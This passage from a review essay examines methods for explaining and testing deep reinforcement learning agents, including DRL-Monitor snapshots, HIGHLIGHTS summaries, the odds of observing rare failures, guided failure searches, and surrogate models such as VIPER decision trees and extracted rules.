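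The most ambitious interpretation of the snapshots was for Ms. Pacman. Early in training, the top snapshots showed Ms. Pacman standing still, and later ones showed the importance of food. Near the end, one snapshot with a negative weight showed the agent avoiding a ghost, but two with positive weights showed it heading for food with a ghost nearby. Dao and colleagues concluded that the agent valued food too highly compared with survival, and that this was the key reason it could not reach human level.

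Three pictures out of 236 are weak evidence for that conclusion. The explanation is plausible, and Greydanus and colleagues gave it some support when they found that their own agent received no penalty for being caught. But the researchers did not test it, for example by moving the ghost and checking whether the agent still went for the food.

The colours can also mislead viewers. Each weight corrects the estimate that the other snapshots give, so a snapshot with a negative weight can show an action with a positive Q-value. Suppose one snapshot has a weight of 1.0, another has a weight of −0.3, and their similarity is 0.9. The model's estimate for the second is 0.9 × 1.0 − 0.3 = 0.6. A viewer who sees its red arrow may think the action is bad, even though its estimated Q-value is positive.

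Another limitation is that the program reconstructs Q-values, while a person wants to predict actions. When two actions have almost equal Q-values, a model that estimates both to within 0.05 may still predict the wrong action. Dao and colleagues also do not report how accurately the final collection of snapshots reproduces the agent's estimates. The check in step 5 applies to each fit during training, but the collection builds up over many fits.

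The snapshots do seem to hold useful information for the network itself. In a later experiment, Dao tagged the experiences that DRL-Monitor had picked out and guaranteed them a share of each training batch. Over five runs each on the Atari games Boxing and Enduro, agents trained this way finished with significantly better scores than agents that drew experiences at random. But a moment can help a network learn without helping a person understand it, as the invented states in *Behaviour Distillation* show.

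### Reducing the number of snapshots

*Learning Sparse Evidence-Driven Interpretation to Understand Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Dao, Huff and Lee, 2021) presents a successor to DRL-Monitor with two changes intended to remove near-duplicates. The successor also forms a chapter of Dao's dissertation.

The new program models state values instead of Q-values. A state value does not depend on a particular action, so two almost identical screens no longer count as different just because the agent moved differently.

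It also hides the parts of each screen that had little influence on the chosen action. It computes a saliency map from the network's first layer, averages the map over several slightly noisy copies of the screen, and rescales it to run from 0 to 1. It then blacks out everything below a threshold, τ (at τ = 0, nothing is hidden), and passes the masked screen through the agent's network. Two Breakout screens with different bricks missing may look the same after masking if only the ball influenced the agent's action.

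Dao tested the program on Pong and Breakout with five thresholds. The error in the table is the typical difference between the value the snapshots predict and the value the agent's network gives.

| Threshold τ | Pong snapshots | Breakout snapshots | Breakout error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 357 | 414 | 0.0 |
| 0.2 | 65 | 152 | 1.30 |
| 0.4 | 82 | 128 | 1.39 |
| 0.6 | 86 | 150 | 1.56 |
| 0.8 | 78 | 124 | 1.82 |

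Masking clearly reduces the number of snapshots, but Dao's description of a decreasing trend fits only the first step. Above a threshold of 0.2, the number for Pong rises to 86 and then falls to 78, and the number for Breakout falls, rises and falls again. Dao gives one count for each setting, so these changes may just be differences between runs. The counts are also slightly uncertain, because plots in the same chapter give 412 and 150 for the first two Breakout settings.

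The Breakout error, by contrast, rises at every step. Each brick is worth one point in this version of the game, so an error of 1.82 is close to the value of two bricks. How serious that is depends on how widely the agent's estimates vary, which Dao does not state. But the program is meant to stop when its error falls below 0.1, or after 2,000 steps at the latest. With errors above 1, none of the masked Breakout models reached that threshold, so their snapshot counts are for models that stopped at the 2,000-step limit.

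Dao attributes the error to masked screens looking more alike. The choice of mask may also contribute. The mask keeps what matters for the next action, but the model has to predict total future reward. In Breakout, the next action depends mostly on the ball and paddle, while future reward depends on how many bricks are left. Hiding the bricks would make two screens with very different values look the same.

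**The comparison with DRL-Monitor.** Dao says that the 764 snapshots for Pong are now "drastically reduced". The drop to 78 is large, but the new experiment differs from the old one in several ways at once:

| | DRL-Monitor | Successor |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's learning algorithm | Double deep Q-network | Proximal Policy Optimization, which adjusts the policy directly |
| What the model predicts | Q-values | State values |
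| Kernel | Radial basis, which fades with distance | Linear |
| Mask | None | Saliency mask |

More than half of the reduction, the drop from 764 to 357, happens before any masking. It could be due to the new algorithm, the switch to state values, the kernel, or a difference in how the two Pong agents play. Tipping's example shows how much difference the kernel alone can make. Only the drop from 357 to between 65 and 86 can be attributed to the mask, since everything else stays the same.

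764 may also be the wrong starting point, because it includes every snapshot that DRL-Monitor ever stored, and only 221 of them were active at the end. The successor's counts appear to refer to the moments its final model uses, which are closer to active snapshots. On that basis, the number rose from 221 to 357 without the mask and fell to 78 with it.

The new linear kernel causes a more basic problem. In this agent, the state value is a weighted sum of the numbers in the network's last hidden layer, plus a constant. A linear kernel compares two moments by multiplying each of these numbers from one moment by the matching number from the other and adding the products, so a model built on it is also a weighted sum of the layer's numbers. If the layer had only two numbers, any two moments, even two from the same dull rally, would be enough to reproduce every state value exactly, as long as one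 moment's numbers were not a multiple of the other's.

This probably explains why the Breakout error is 0.0 without a mask. It also means the number of snapshots may reflect the size and structure of the network's last layer more than how many different things the agent does. With a kernel that fades with distance, a snapshot can help reconstruct only moments that resemble it, which is closer to what people mean by a representative example.

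Dao offers some evidence that the snapshots are varied. The snapshots are spread fairly evenly across a t-SNE plot of the Breakout agent's states. Dao judged this by eye, but it could be measured, for example by the distance from each state to its nearest snapshot.

Dao compared the Breakout snapshots at thresholds of 0.6 and 0.8. Three that appeared in both sets showed the agent aiming at a brick that was hard to reach, saving the ball, and playing a trick shot that earned a long run of points. Three that were discarded at the higher threshold were similar to snapshots that remained. But the 0.8 set, though smaller, also contained new snapshots, including a shot at the last brick and a missed ball that lost the agent a life. A viewer who saw only the 0.6 set might not have seen that missed ball.

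### The time it would take to read them

Neither the DRL-Monitor paper nor Dao's dissertation reports a test with human readers. The researchers interpreted the snapshots themselves and timed nobody. At ten seconds per snapshot, the assumption used earlier for saliency maps, the reading times would be:

| Snapshots | Number | Time at ten seconds each |
|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pacman, all stored | 993 | 2 hours 46 minutes |
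| Pong, all stored | 764 | 2 hours 7 minutes |
| Pong, active only | 221 | 37 minutes |
| Pong, successor without a mask | 357 | 1 hour |
| Breakout, successor at τ = 0.8 | 124 | 21 minutes |
| Pong, successor at τ = 0.8 | 78 | 13 minutes |

Even the longest of these is a tiny fraction of the 150 hours needed to read a map for every decision in an hour of play. But ten seconds may be too short for a snapshot. Because a snapshot is a still image, Dao had to draw arrows on the Breakout pictures to show which way the ball was moving. A viewer also has to work out what the agent did next and why the moment was worth keeping, without seeing the surrounding seconds as they would in a HIGHLIGHTS clip.

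Reading 78 frames picked at random from a game of Pong would also take 13 minutes. Ribeiro and colleagues found that their selection helped people more than a random one, but Dao did not make that comparison. A fair test would show some people the 78 snapshots and others 78 random frames, then ask both groups to predict the agent's actions in new situations, as Lage and colleagues did.

Dao acknowledges in the concluding chapter that the number of snapshots still has to come down for human readers. The chapter proposes sorting them into groups, so that a person could study a broader pattern of behaviour instead of one moment at a time. If the 78 Pong snapshots fell into eight groups, a reader might need to look closely at only one from each, but a person or a program would first have to decide which snapshots belong together.

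## What a short selection can miss

Studying one Pong snapshot from each group is enough only if the groups include everything the agent does. *Coverage* is how much of an agent's range of behaviour a set of explanations represents. Amir and colleagues treat it as a separate aim from importance. A high-coverage summary of a search-and-rescue robot would show the robot avoiding collapses, but also moving with poor visibility, coming across a fire and looking for victims who are far apart.

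A small review budget limits coverage. If the robot faces 40 kinds of situation and each clip shows one, five clips cover at most an eighth of them. Amir and colleagues mention looking for the smallest summary that guarantees a certain coverage, instead of fixing the budget. That summary could have 40 clips, and *SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025) points out that people can watch only a limited number. Someone also has to decide what counts as a different situation, since the same Pong agent's situations could be divided into three kinds or 300.

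### The odds of seeing a rare behaviour

Suppose a behaviour occurs in a share p of *episodes*, meaning complete runs of a task, such as one game. A random episode lacks it with probability 1 − p. If the episodes are independent, the chance that n of them all lack it is

chance of missing the behaviour = (1 − p)ⁿ

If a behaviour appears in a proportion p of episodes, the chance that n independently sampled episodes all miss it is (1 − p)^n. For a 95 per cent chance of seeing the behaviour at least once, this has to be 0.05 or less, so n must be at least ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p). Since ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p for small p, the number of episodes needed for a rare behaviour is about 3/p.

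| Share of episodes with the behaviour | Chance that five random episodes include it | Episodes needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 41% | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 4.9% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.5% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 110,000 | 0.005% | About 330,000 |

Watching 2,995 episodes at a minute each would take about 50 hours. Five random clips are even less likely to show the behaviour than five full episodes, because a clip of a few seconds can miss it even when taken from an episode that contains it.

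The last row describes a real agent. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained simulated humanoids to stand without falling. The typical agent fell once in 110,000 episodes, so testing it reliably on random episodes would have taken more episodes than training it, which took fewer than 300,000.

A few episodes without a failure are weak evidence that an agent is reliable. An agent that fails in 45 per cent of episodes has a 5 per cent chance of completing five without a failure, so five good episodes cannot rule out that failure rate at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. After 3,000 good episodes, the upper limit on the failure rate is about one in 1,000 at the same confidence level.

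Seeing every rare behaviour is harder than seeing one. If an agent has ten behaviours that each occur in one episode in 1,000, someone who watches 3,000 episodes has only about a 60 per cent chance of seeing all ten. Raising that to 95 per cent takes about 5,300 episodes.

### When deliberate selection does better

A selection program can beat these odds because a computer goes through the episodes and the person watches only the result:

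chance of seeing the behaviour = chance that it occurs in the recordings × chance that the program then selects it

HIGHLIGHTS built its summaries from 50 games. A behaviour that occurs in one game in 1,000 has a 4.9 per cent chance of occurring in 50, so even perfect selection could not show it more often than that. With 3,000 games, the chance rises to 95 per cent, and the extra games add only computing time. The program would then be more likely than five random episodes to show the behaviour if it selected it, when present, more than about one time in 190. Most sensible scoring methods should be enough for this, unless they systematically rank the behaviour low.

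A short selection could miss a dangerous state if the agent does not know that the state is dangerous, as in the earlier example of Ms. Pacman and the ghosts. Similarly, a self-driving car trained in a simulator where pedestrians always wait for a gap in the traffic might not recognize the danger when somebody steps out in front of it on a real road.

| | Keep speed | Brake | Steer left | Steer right | Best − worst |
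|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's Q-values | 9.0 | 8.8 | 8.9 | 8.9 | 0.2 |
| Returns it would actually get | −50 | 8 | −5 | 2 | 58 |

When a driving agent fails to detect a danger, its Q-values are the same as on an open road. All three versions of the importance score therefore rank the moment near the bottom, and HIGHLIGHTS-DIV would probably discard it too. The viewer would see the car handle only the dangers it detects, and so might trust it more.

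Other ways of selecting moments are less vulnerable to mistaken Q-values. A program that counts how often the agent visits each state would flag a pedestrian in the road as rare. StateMask measures the rewards an agent actually receives, so it should mark the moment as important if the simulator penalizes collisions. But neither program can select the moment if pedestrians in the simulator never step into the road.

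The thought experiment shows that an agent's ignorance can keep a summary from revealing that ignorance, but not how often this happens. A result from Amir and Amir's first experiment fits the idea: participants significantly preferred HIGHLIGHTS summaries to the alternatives only for the Ms. Pacman agent with the most training. The less trained agents' Q-values may have been too inaccurate for picking good moments, but those agents also had fewer skills to show.

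Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal (2019), in *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tested a case much like that of the imaginary car. They trained a driving agent in a simulator with careful pedestrians, then generated 16 pictures of situations in which it predicted little future reward. The pictures showed other cars, traffic lights and junctions, but no imminent collision with a person. In a second simulator, the agent ran over people who crossed the road while looking at their phones.

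The clue was that the pictures showed no pedestrians. The researchers knew to look for them because they had designed both simulators, but someone inspecting an unfamiliar agent would have to think of pedestrians unprompted.

### Summaries that mislead

A summary can also give a false impression of behaviour it does include. Amir and Amir showed some participants the first five clips of an agent's play, as if they had run out of time to watch more. These clips were especially misleading in what should have been the easiest comparison, between agents with 200 and 2,000 games of training. Participants often described the better agent's play as risky, although it averaged 3,826 points and the other averaged 2,262.

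Participants also seemed unable to tell how much a summary had helped them. When they compared the agent trained for 400 games with the one trained for 2,000, they chose correctly more often with HIGHLIGHTS clips than with random ones but were no more confident. Amir and Amir suggest that people may think a short summary is sufficient because they do not know what it left out.

Sequeira and Gervasio tested how the choice of moments affects people's judgements of three Frogger agents. They analysed answers from 77 people, each of whom saw six of 11 kinds of summary. Most kinds had four clips of about five seconds. Participants rated whether each agent could reach advanced levels and how much help it needed. The researchers compared these ratings with the levels the agents reached and the lives they lost. In the table, 0 means that people judged the agents' relative performance correctly, and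 1 is the largest possible error.

| Clips in the summary | Error about levels | Error about help needed |
|---|---|---|
| Four common states | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| Four rare states | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| Two common and two rare states | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Four high points | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| Four low points | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Two high and two low points | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| One clip of each of six types | 0.52 | 0.24 |

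People who saw only common states had a good idea of how far the agents could get but a poor idea of how much help they needed. The opposite was true for people who saw only rare states. Showing two clips of each worked well for both questions without making the summary any longer. This pattern is clear, but small differences may mean little because about 42 people saw each kind of summary.

The summary with six types of clip led to large errors and the lowest confidence, so more variety was not always better. Sequeira and Gervasio think that the mixture confused people and that the many clips of rare or uncertain moments made the agents look worse than they were. They suggest briefly describing what each clip illustrates and adding figures on the agent's overall performance.

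Diversity also helped with Ms. Pacman, but only in the hardest comparison, between the agents trained for 200 and 400 games. The odds of a correct choice were 4.2 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV as with HIGHLIGHTS. Participants often mentioned a clip in which a ghost caught the weaker agent.

### Searching for failures

Instead of waiting for a failure to turn up in recordings, a program can look for one. Rupprecht and colleagues generated their pictures as follows:

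1. They recorded 10,000 frames of the agent's play and trained a network to compress each frame into 100 numbers and redraw it. The training gave extra weight to the parts of the screen that affected the agent most.
2. They chose a target, such as a low Q-value for even the best action, or a wide gap between the best and worst actions.
3. A program adjusted the 100 numbers until the redrawn frame met the target.
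4. A person looked at a handful of the results.

In Seaquest, the researchers asked for states in which the agent gave a high value to a particular action. Whichever action they asked for, many of the pictures showed a submarine that was almost out of oxygen. The only sensible choice in that situation is to go up, so the pictures suggested that the agent had not learned to surface. When the researchers watched it play, suffocation was its main cause of death. A fault that common would probably have shown up in a few random games too.

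The method can produce states that are not in the recordings. More than a fifth of the pixels differed from the closest recorded frame in 73 per cent of the generated driving pictures. But the pictures can lose important details. An agent that saw only redrawn frames scored as well as usual in Pong, but its score fell from 64 to 31 in Q*bert. The search also relies on the agent's estimates, so it cannot directly show a danger that the agent does not recognize.

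Uesato and colleagues avoided this problem by learning from actual failures. A well-trained agent fails too rarely to provide enough examples, so they used records from earlier in training, when the agent failed more often. They trained a network on these records to predict the risk of failure from the starting conditions and the stage of training. They then drew many starting conditions, ran the finished agent from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed.

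Finding a failure in the humanoid agent typically took 33 episodes, instead of 110,000 with random testing. Training the predictor took 70 minutes and the search took six, while random testing would have taken 77 hours on average. For a driving agent, finding a failure took five episodes instead of 1,000.

The method assumes that the finished agent fails in ways related to its earlier failures, but earlier test results can be out of date. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DreamTest*, reran 4,547 recorded tests of a parking agent after it had finished training. The agent passed 71 tests that it had failed before, more than half of the recorded failures, and failed 20 that it had passed.

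DreamTest learns from the training records how episodes unfold step by step, then predicts what would happen from a new starting point and estimates whether the agent would fail. With the same number of simulator runs, its best versions outperformed the best alternatives, finding 29 per cent more new failures for the parking agent, 22 per cent more for a humanoid and 79 per cent more for a self-driving car. It was also the best at predicting failures under conditions outside the training range, such as unfamiliar parking spaces and roads with more bends. But it only varies settings that the simulator already has, so it can't test the agent on a pedestrian with a phone unless someone adds one to the simulator.

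A search also needs a signal that separates near-failures from easy successes. In *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026) tested four agents that each failed between 56 and 226 times in 100,000 random tests. The table shows the average number of tests before the first failure. MDPFuzz is an existing method that relies largely on rewards, and PRT is the researchers' own method.

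| Task | Random | MDPFuzz | PRT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 492 | 2,341 | 63 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 533 | 616 | 70 |
| Driving a car up a hill | 2,177 | 96 | 444 |
| Walking humanoid | 1,261 | 1,268 | 525 |

In the pole-balancing task, every successful run earns the same reward, so MDPFuzz cannot use reward to identify the runs that came close to failing. Nearly equal Q-values cause the same problem for HIGHLIGHTS. Rewards were a better guide in the hill task, where low-scoring successes surrounded the failures.

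PRT needs a person to say what makes the task hard, such as a high starting speed. It tests those conditions first and then keeps choosing tests far from those it has already tried. How well this works depends on the person's guess. In the hill task, PRT needed more tests than MDPFuzz, partly because the failures were not quite where the researchers expected, although PRT still found the first failure in less time.

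A search can also keep finding the same failure, much as HIGHLIGHTS can fill a summary with narrow escapes. In *The Pursuit of Diversity*, Bartlett, Liem and Panichella (2025) modified a search program to look for tests that were likely to fail and different from those already chosen. They grouped the failures by the agent's movements. The modified program found up to 83 per cent more distinct failures for a self-driving car and up to 40 per cent more for a parking agent. The grouping also saves human effort, because a person can watch one failure from each group.

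### What summaries and tests are each good for

Tests can also estimate how often an agent fails, which a handful of clips cannot do. Uesato and colleagues focused their tests on risky conditions, then corrected for this by giving less weight to failures in conditions they had tested unusually often. They needed 15,000 episodes to estimate the humanoid's failure rate to within a factor of three, 95 per cent of the time, while random testing needed 510,000.

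They also tried to find the most reliable of 50 versions of the humanoid agent. Random testing found no failures in 36 of them, so it could not rank those versions. The guided tests led them to a version that was more than three times as reliable.

Summaries are better for getting to know an agent. Amir and colleagues call them a starting point, because a summary may leave out situations that matter to a particular user, who should be able to ask for more. Summaries can also help people choose between agents. In *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025), participants who saw demonstrations selected for their contrasts ended up with agents that averaged 9.77, compared with 9.02 for those who saw random demonstrations. But the better of two agents may still be unsafe. Unless a model is small enough for a mathematical proof, evidence that it rarely crashes has to come from tests.

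However, tests detect only failures that someone has defined. The Frogger agent with the 10,000-point penalty for drowning would pass any test for drowning, because it stayed out of the river. None of the summaries Sequeira and Gervasio tried showed people where this agent needed practice, but people who saw its most common states judged fairly accurately where it spent its time. That could prompt someone to test whether it ever crosses the river.

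## Replacing the agent with a model small enough to read

Clips and failure tests both leave a person guessing about the situations they do not include. A surrogate model avoids this problem because it gives an action for every possible state. An invented decision tree for Pong might have just two questions:

1. Is the ball above the top edge of the paddle? If so, move up.
2. If not, is it below the bottom edge? If so, move down. Otherwise, stay still.

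A person can read a small decision tree in seconds and work out what it would do on any screen, including screens that never came up in play. But the tree may not match the agent's network, and one that does may be too long to read.

How much a mismatch matters depends on how people use the tree. If the network still controls the paddle and the tree only explains the network's moves, every mismatch is an error in the explanation. If the tree replaces the network, mismatches don't matter as long as the tree plays well.

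### Explaining a network or doing without one

For high-stakes decisions, Rudin and colleagues recommend using a simple model if possible, instead of explaining a complicated one afterwards. They argue that a surrogate must sometimes disagree with the network, because if it always agreed, nobody would need the network. When a surrogate makes a strange decision, a person cannot tell whether the network made a mistake or the surrogate misrepresented it.

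One of their examples is COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts reoffending and influences bail, sentencing and parole decisions in the United States. Its formula is secret, so the news organization ProPublica studied an approximation of it. Race mattered in the approximation, so ProPublica concluded that COMPAS depended on race in ways that age and criminal history did not explain. Rudin and colleagues call this faulty logic, since a variable can matter in an approximation without mattering in the original. They add that COMPAS may need more than 130 variables, yet seems no more accurate than a very small decision tree that uses a couple of them.

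They also deny that simple models are generally less accurate. On many problems, they expect a large number of models to perform about equally well, and some of those to be simple. However, most of their evidence comes from tasks with labelled examples, which reinforcement learning lacks.

Training a simple policy directly has been harder. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) reports that an earlier method for training decision trees by reinforcement learning failed even at balancing a pole on a moving cart. The paper cites research suggesting that deep networks do better because they are easier to train, not because simpler models can't represent the same behaviour. If that is right, researchers can train a network, copy its behaviour into a tree and discard the network. Rudin and colleagues' objection to surrogates would no longer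 apply, because the tree would be the agent.

### How VIPER turns a network into a tree

The program that Bastani and colleagues wrote for this purpose, VIPER, works in rounds:

1. The network plays some games, and VIPER records each state with the action the network chose.
2. VIPER draws a training set from the records, picking a state more often if a mistake there could be costly.
3. A standard algorithm fits a decision tree to the training set.
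4. The tree plays the next games. VIPER labels each state the tree reaches with the action the network would have taken, adds these examples to the records and returns to step 2.
5. After a fixed number of rounds, VIPER keeps the best tree.

The tree has to play in step 4 because it makes mistakes that the network does not. If it leaves the Pong paddle too low, it has to recover from a position that may never occur in the network's games. *MAVIPER* (2022) extends the method to several agents that act in the same environment.

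The weight VIPER gives to a state in step 2 is

weight = V(s) − min Q(s, a)

If the network always takes the action with the highest Q-value, this weight equals the state importance that HIGHLIGHTS uses to choose clips. In the earlier Pong example, the weight is close to 0 while the ball is far away and about 1.6 when a wrong move would miss the ball. For networks without Q-values, VIPER uses the logarithm of each action's probability instead.

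Bastani and colleagues use a small artificial environment to show why counting how often a policy agrees with the expert is not enough to judge it. One policy agrees in almost every state but earns nothing, because its rare disagreement loses the whole reward. Another disagrees much more often but collects nearly all of the reward, and it scores better on their weighted measure.

The weighting suits a tree that will replace the network better than one meant to explain it. VIPER rarely trains the tree on states with a weight near 0, so the tree may act quite differently from the network there without lowering its score. Someone who used a tree that plays perfectly to learn whether the network's paddle drifts or returns to the middle between shots could get the wrong answer.

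### What VIPER's trees achieved

VIPER's trees had fewer than 1,000 nodes and were about a tenth the size of those from DAGGER, an earlier method that ignores Q-values. They matched the original networks' perfect scores in Atari Pong, a simplified Pong and the pole-balancing task. For Atari Pong, the tree received a symbolic description of the game instead of the pixels.

The researchers wanted small trees mainly so that a computer could prove things about them. In the simplified Pong, a wall replaces the opponent, and the player loses if the ball gets past a paddle at the bottom. Five numbers describe each state: two for the ball's position, two for its velocity and one for the paddle's position. To prove that the tree never loses, it is enough to show that a ball starting in the upper half of the court always returns there within 40 steps. The tree divides the states into regions, and within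 each region the ball and paddle move according to simple linear equations. The claim therefore becomes a long list of linear inequalities, which standard software can check.

The check found a starting position from which the tree lost, although the tree had a perfect score in play. A person watching clips would probably miss such a rare fault, and a person reading several hundred branches might too. Making the paddle slightly longer fixed the problem, so the proof applies to a somewhat easier game.

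The other proofs were more limited. For Atari Pong, Bastani and colleagues could verify that the tree was robust to small changes in its input, but not that it would never lose, because they had no equations for how the game works. Their safety check for the pole covered only the first ten steps and used a linear approximation of the physics.

A tree small enough for a computer to check can still take a person a long time to read. A tree with 999 nodes has 499 questions and 500 endings, and if it is balanced, each ending is about nine questions deep. At 30 seconds per path, which is only an assumption, reading all 500 paths would take a little over four hours. That is far less than the 150 hours needed for an hour's worth of saliency maps, and it stays the same however long the agent plays. But the reader would have to remember hundreds of paths to form an overall picture.

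Some of those nodes may be unnecessary. VIPER fits its trees with CART, an algorithm that chooses one question at a time and never revises its choices. Rudin and colleagues give an example from a standard classification problem, in which CART produced a tree with 16 endings that was right on 69.4 per cent of new cases. A newer algorithm that searches for the best tree overall produced one with nine endings that was right on 73.2 per cent. In 2021 such algorithms could handle thousands of examples with tens of yes-or-no variables in about ten minutes, but larger problems were still difficult. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023), which optimizes tree policies directly, also finds that VIPER's trees do not achieve the best balance between size and performance.

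### Grouping states into a graph

A tree gives the next action but not what the agent will do after that. *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Topin and Veloso, 2019) addresses this with an *abstract policy graph*. Each node is a group of states the agent treats alike, and each arrow gives the probability of moving from one group to another.

Their program first sorts recorded states by the action the agent takes. Within each group, it then measures how strongly each yes-or-no feature affects the state value:

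importance = (average value without the feature − average value with it) × √(share without × share with)

Suppose an agent loses one point for every step it takes to build a product. In one group of states, half include a certain component. The average value is −2 with the component and −6 without it, so the size of the component's importance is 4 × √(0.5 × 0.5) = 2. This exceeds the researchers' threshold of 1 for such tasks, so the program splits the group in two. It keeps splitting until no feature's importance exceeds the threshold, then counts how often the agent moves between groups.

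Topin and Veloso tested the graphs on invented manufacturing tasks in which an agent had to make components in the right order. With 32,768 possible states, the program correctly identified which features mattered in a state more than 93 per cent of the time when given a tenth of the states, and 98.7 per cent when given 80 per cent of them. The graphs also correctly predicted the agent's later actions when the outcome of each action was certain. When outcomes were uncertain because components could survive being used, the predictions became steadily less accurate for actions further ahead.

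The most encouraging result for human readers is how slowly the graphs grew. As the number of components rose from 5 to 30, the number of states rose from 32 to more than a billion, but the number of nodes grew more slowly than the number of components. This is partly because Topin and Veloso kept the expected number of actions at about twice the number of components, so the largest tasks were only about six times as long as the smallest. The results support the idea that reading effort depends on how many different things an agent does, not on how many states exist. They don't show that graphs stay small when behaviour becomes more varied. The policies also came from an exact planning method, and a neural network's behaviour may be less orderly.

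### One rule for a trading agent

Some models are much shorter than VIPER's trees. *So, Tell Me About Your Policy* (Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli, 2025) copies agents into a softmax regression, which scores each action by multiplying every feature of the state by a weight and adding the results, then converts the scores into probabilities. A person reads the weights to understand the model.

The method trains the simple model to give actions probabilities similar to the original agent's and to favour actions with a high *advantage*, the Q-value of the action minus the state value. Like VIPER's weighting, the second aim puts more emphasis on decisions that affect the reward. Unlike VIPER, the method needs only a fixed set of recordings, so training doesn't require querying the original agent on new states.

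Including the advantage raised the average reward and made results more consistent in a pole-balancing task, where small errors quickly add up. In Mountain Car, where a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley, small errors matter less and imitation alone worked well.

The researchers also applied the method to an agent that traded a financial asset. The agent consisted of large collections of decision trees, and standard importance scores suggested most of its many inputs mattered. The simple model amounted to one rule: buy if buy orders at the best price exceed sell orders, and bet on a fall if the reverse is true. The rule makes a profit when trading is free, as it was in this test.

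A market expert could understand and question this rule immediately. It is less certain that the rule describes the original agent, because Dispoto and colleagues compare the two mainly by profit, and different trades can earn similar profits. The rule may capture the core of the agent's strategy, or it may be a different, simpler strategy that works about as well. Counting how often the two made the same trade would help to settle this.

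### Turning written explanations into rules that can play

*Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (Terra, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that writes explanations of an agent's behaviour and tests them. The program first replaces each number in a state with a level, such as "low" or "high". For each action, it finds the combinations of levels that occur most often and puts them into a sentence. For example, an agent that adjusts mobile-phone antennas might tilt one upwards when interference is below medium, throughput is low and three other conditions hold. The program then treats the sentences as rules, checks how often they give the agent's recorded action, and uses them to control the task.

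The researchers also tried using three language models to write the sentences, but the results left out information and contained mistakes, so the program uses a fixed template.

The table shows results for four tasks. The first three rows are averages over several settings, and the last two are individual rule sets. In the antenna task, the original agent earned an average reward of 0.554 per step, out of a possible 1.

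| Task and number of levels | Conditions to read | Actions that match the agent's | Result when the rules take control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pole balancing, 2 levels | 13.6 | 73% | 17% of the highest score |
| Landing a spacecraft, 2 levels | 24.4 | 41% | Negative reward |
| Mountain Car, 2 levels | 7.6 | 75% | Reaches the goal in some runs |
| Antenna tilt, 2 levels | 16.8 | 70% | 0.544 |
| Antenna tilt, 6 levels | 20.0 | 80% | 0.505 |

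The rules for pole balancing and Mountain Car match the agent about equally often, but only the Mountain Car rules succeed at their task. Terra and colleagues explain that a few wrong actions in critical states can make a run fail. In the antenna task, the rules that match the agent more often earn less reward. This may be partly chance, since each simulation was demanding to run, but it is another reason not to use performance as a measure of fidelity. The last column is the relevant one for readers who want to replace the agent, and the third is for those who want to understand it.

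Greater fidelity also took more reading. Across the four tasks, going from two levels to six increased the average number of conditions from 14.8 to 21.3 and the average share of matching actions from 75 to 80 per cent. The average number of contradictions, in which the same condition appears under two different actions, fell from 2.9 to 0.6, so the longer text may be less confusing.

### Ten rules for a warehouse robot

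Logic can express relationships between objects more compactly than a list of levels. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues, 2026) uses a program that searches for the shortest set of logical rules consistent with recorded decisions. A person first has to define the terms the rules may use. For robots that fetch shelves in a warehouse, the terms included what the robot is carrying and the direction and distance of requested shelves, delivery points and other robots.

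The result for one robot was a list of ten rules. Under one of them, the robot turns right if it is carrying a requested shelf and a delivery point is to the east. Veronese and colleagues describe the rules as readable and apparently meaningful, and a person could read all ten in a few minutes.

But the rules account for less than a third of what the robots do. The researchers measured this with an *activation rate*, which is how often the rules gave the action that a robot took. It rose from about 8 per cent early in training to almost 30 per cent at the end. Even the final figure may be too high, because the measure doesn't penalize rules for also giving actions that the robot did not take. Rules that allowed every action in every state would score 100 per cent.

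The rules for loading a shelf were much more reliable than those for moving. Loading has one clear purpose, while a robot can turn right either directly or by turning left three times. The loading rules also held up fairly well in larger warehouses. A reader could tell which of the ten rules to rely on more only if the list showed each rule's activation rate.

### A small tree for each decision

A tree can also show possible futures instead of tests of the current state. In *SPOTting the Future* (Gozlan and Goldman, 2026), a program called SPOT starts from the current state and samples 100 actions from the agent's policy. It simulates the result of each distinct action, then repeats this from each new state. With four possible actions, a tree three levels deep has at most 84 branches. Each branch shows how often the policy chose that action and what reward followed.

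Gozlan and Goldman used SPOT on an agent that controls traffic lights. A second program turns each tree into a short paragraph for a human operator, with a recommendation to trust the agent, watch it or intervene. In one test, a stationary car blocked a lane beyond the range of the sensors, so they detected only light traffic. The agent strongly preferred to keep the current signal, but SPOT recommended intervening because another signal led to shorter expected waits. A standard method that scores the importance of each input did not reveal the problem.

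This works only if the simulator used to look ahead represents the blocked road, and a real traffic centre might not know about the car either. Gozlan and Goldman illustrate the recommendations with two decisions, too few to judge how often operators would get false alarms.

SPOT also differs from the other models here by explaining one decision at a time. The agent makes a decision every five seconds, or 720 an hour. An operator who spent ten seconds on each paragraph would need two hours to read an hour's worth, so in practice the operator would have to rely on the recommendations and read only the paragraphs that need attention. Gozlan and Goldman propose combining trees from critical states into a summary of the whole policy, but have not yet built this. They also plan to study how people use the explanations.

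### Whether there is less work to do

Dao and Lee say decision trees and extracted rules are hard to scale, yet they consider surrogate models the most promising direction. Both judgements are reasonable. Ten rules or a single trading strategy take far less time to read than thousands of maps, but the time saved depends on work people do beforehand and checks they do afterwards.

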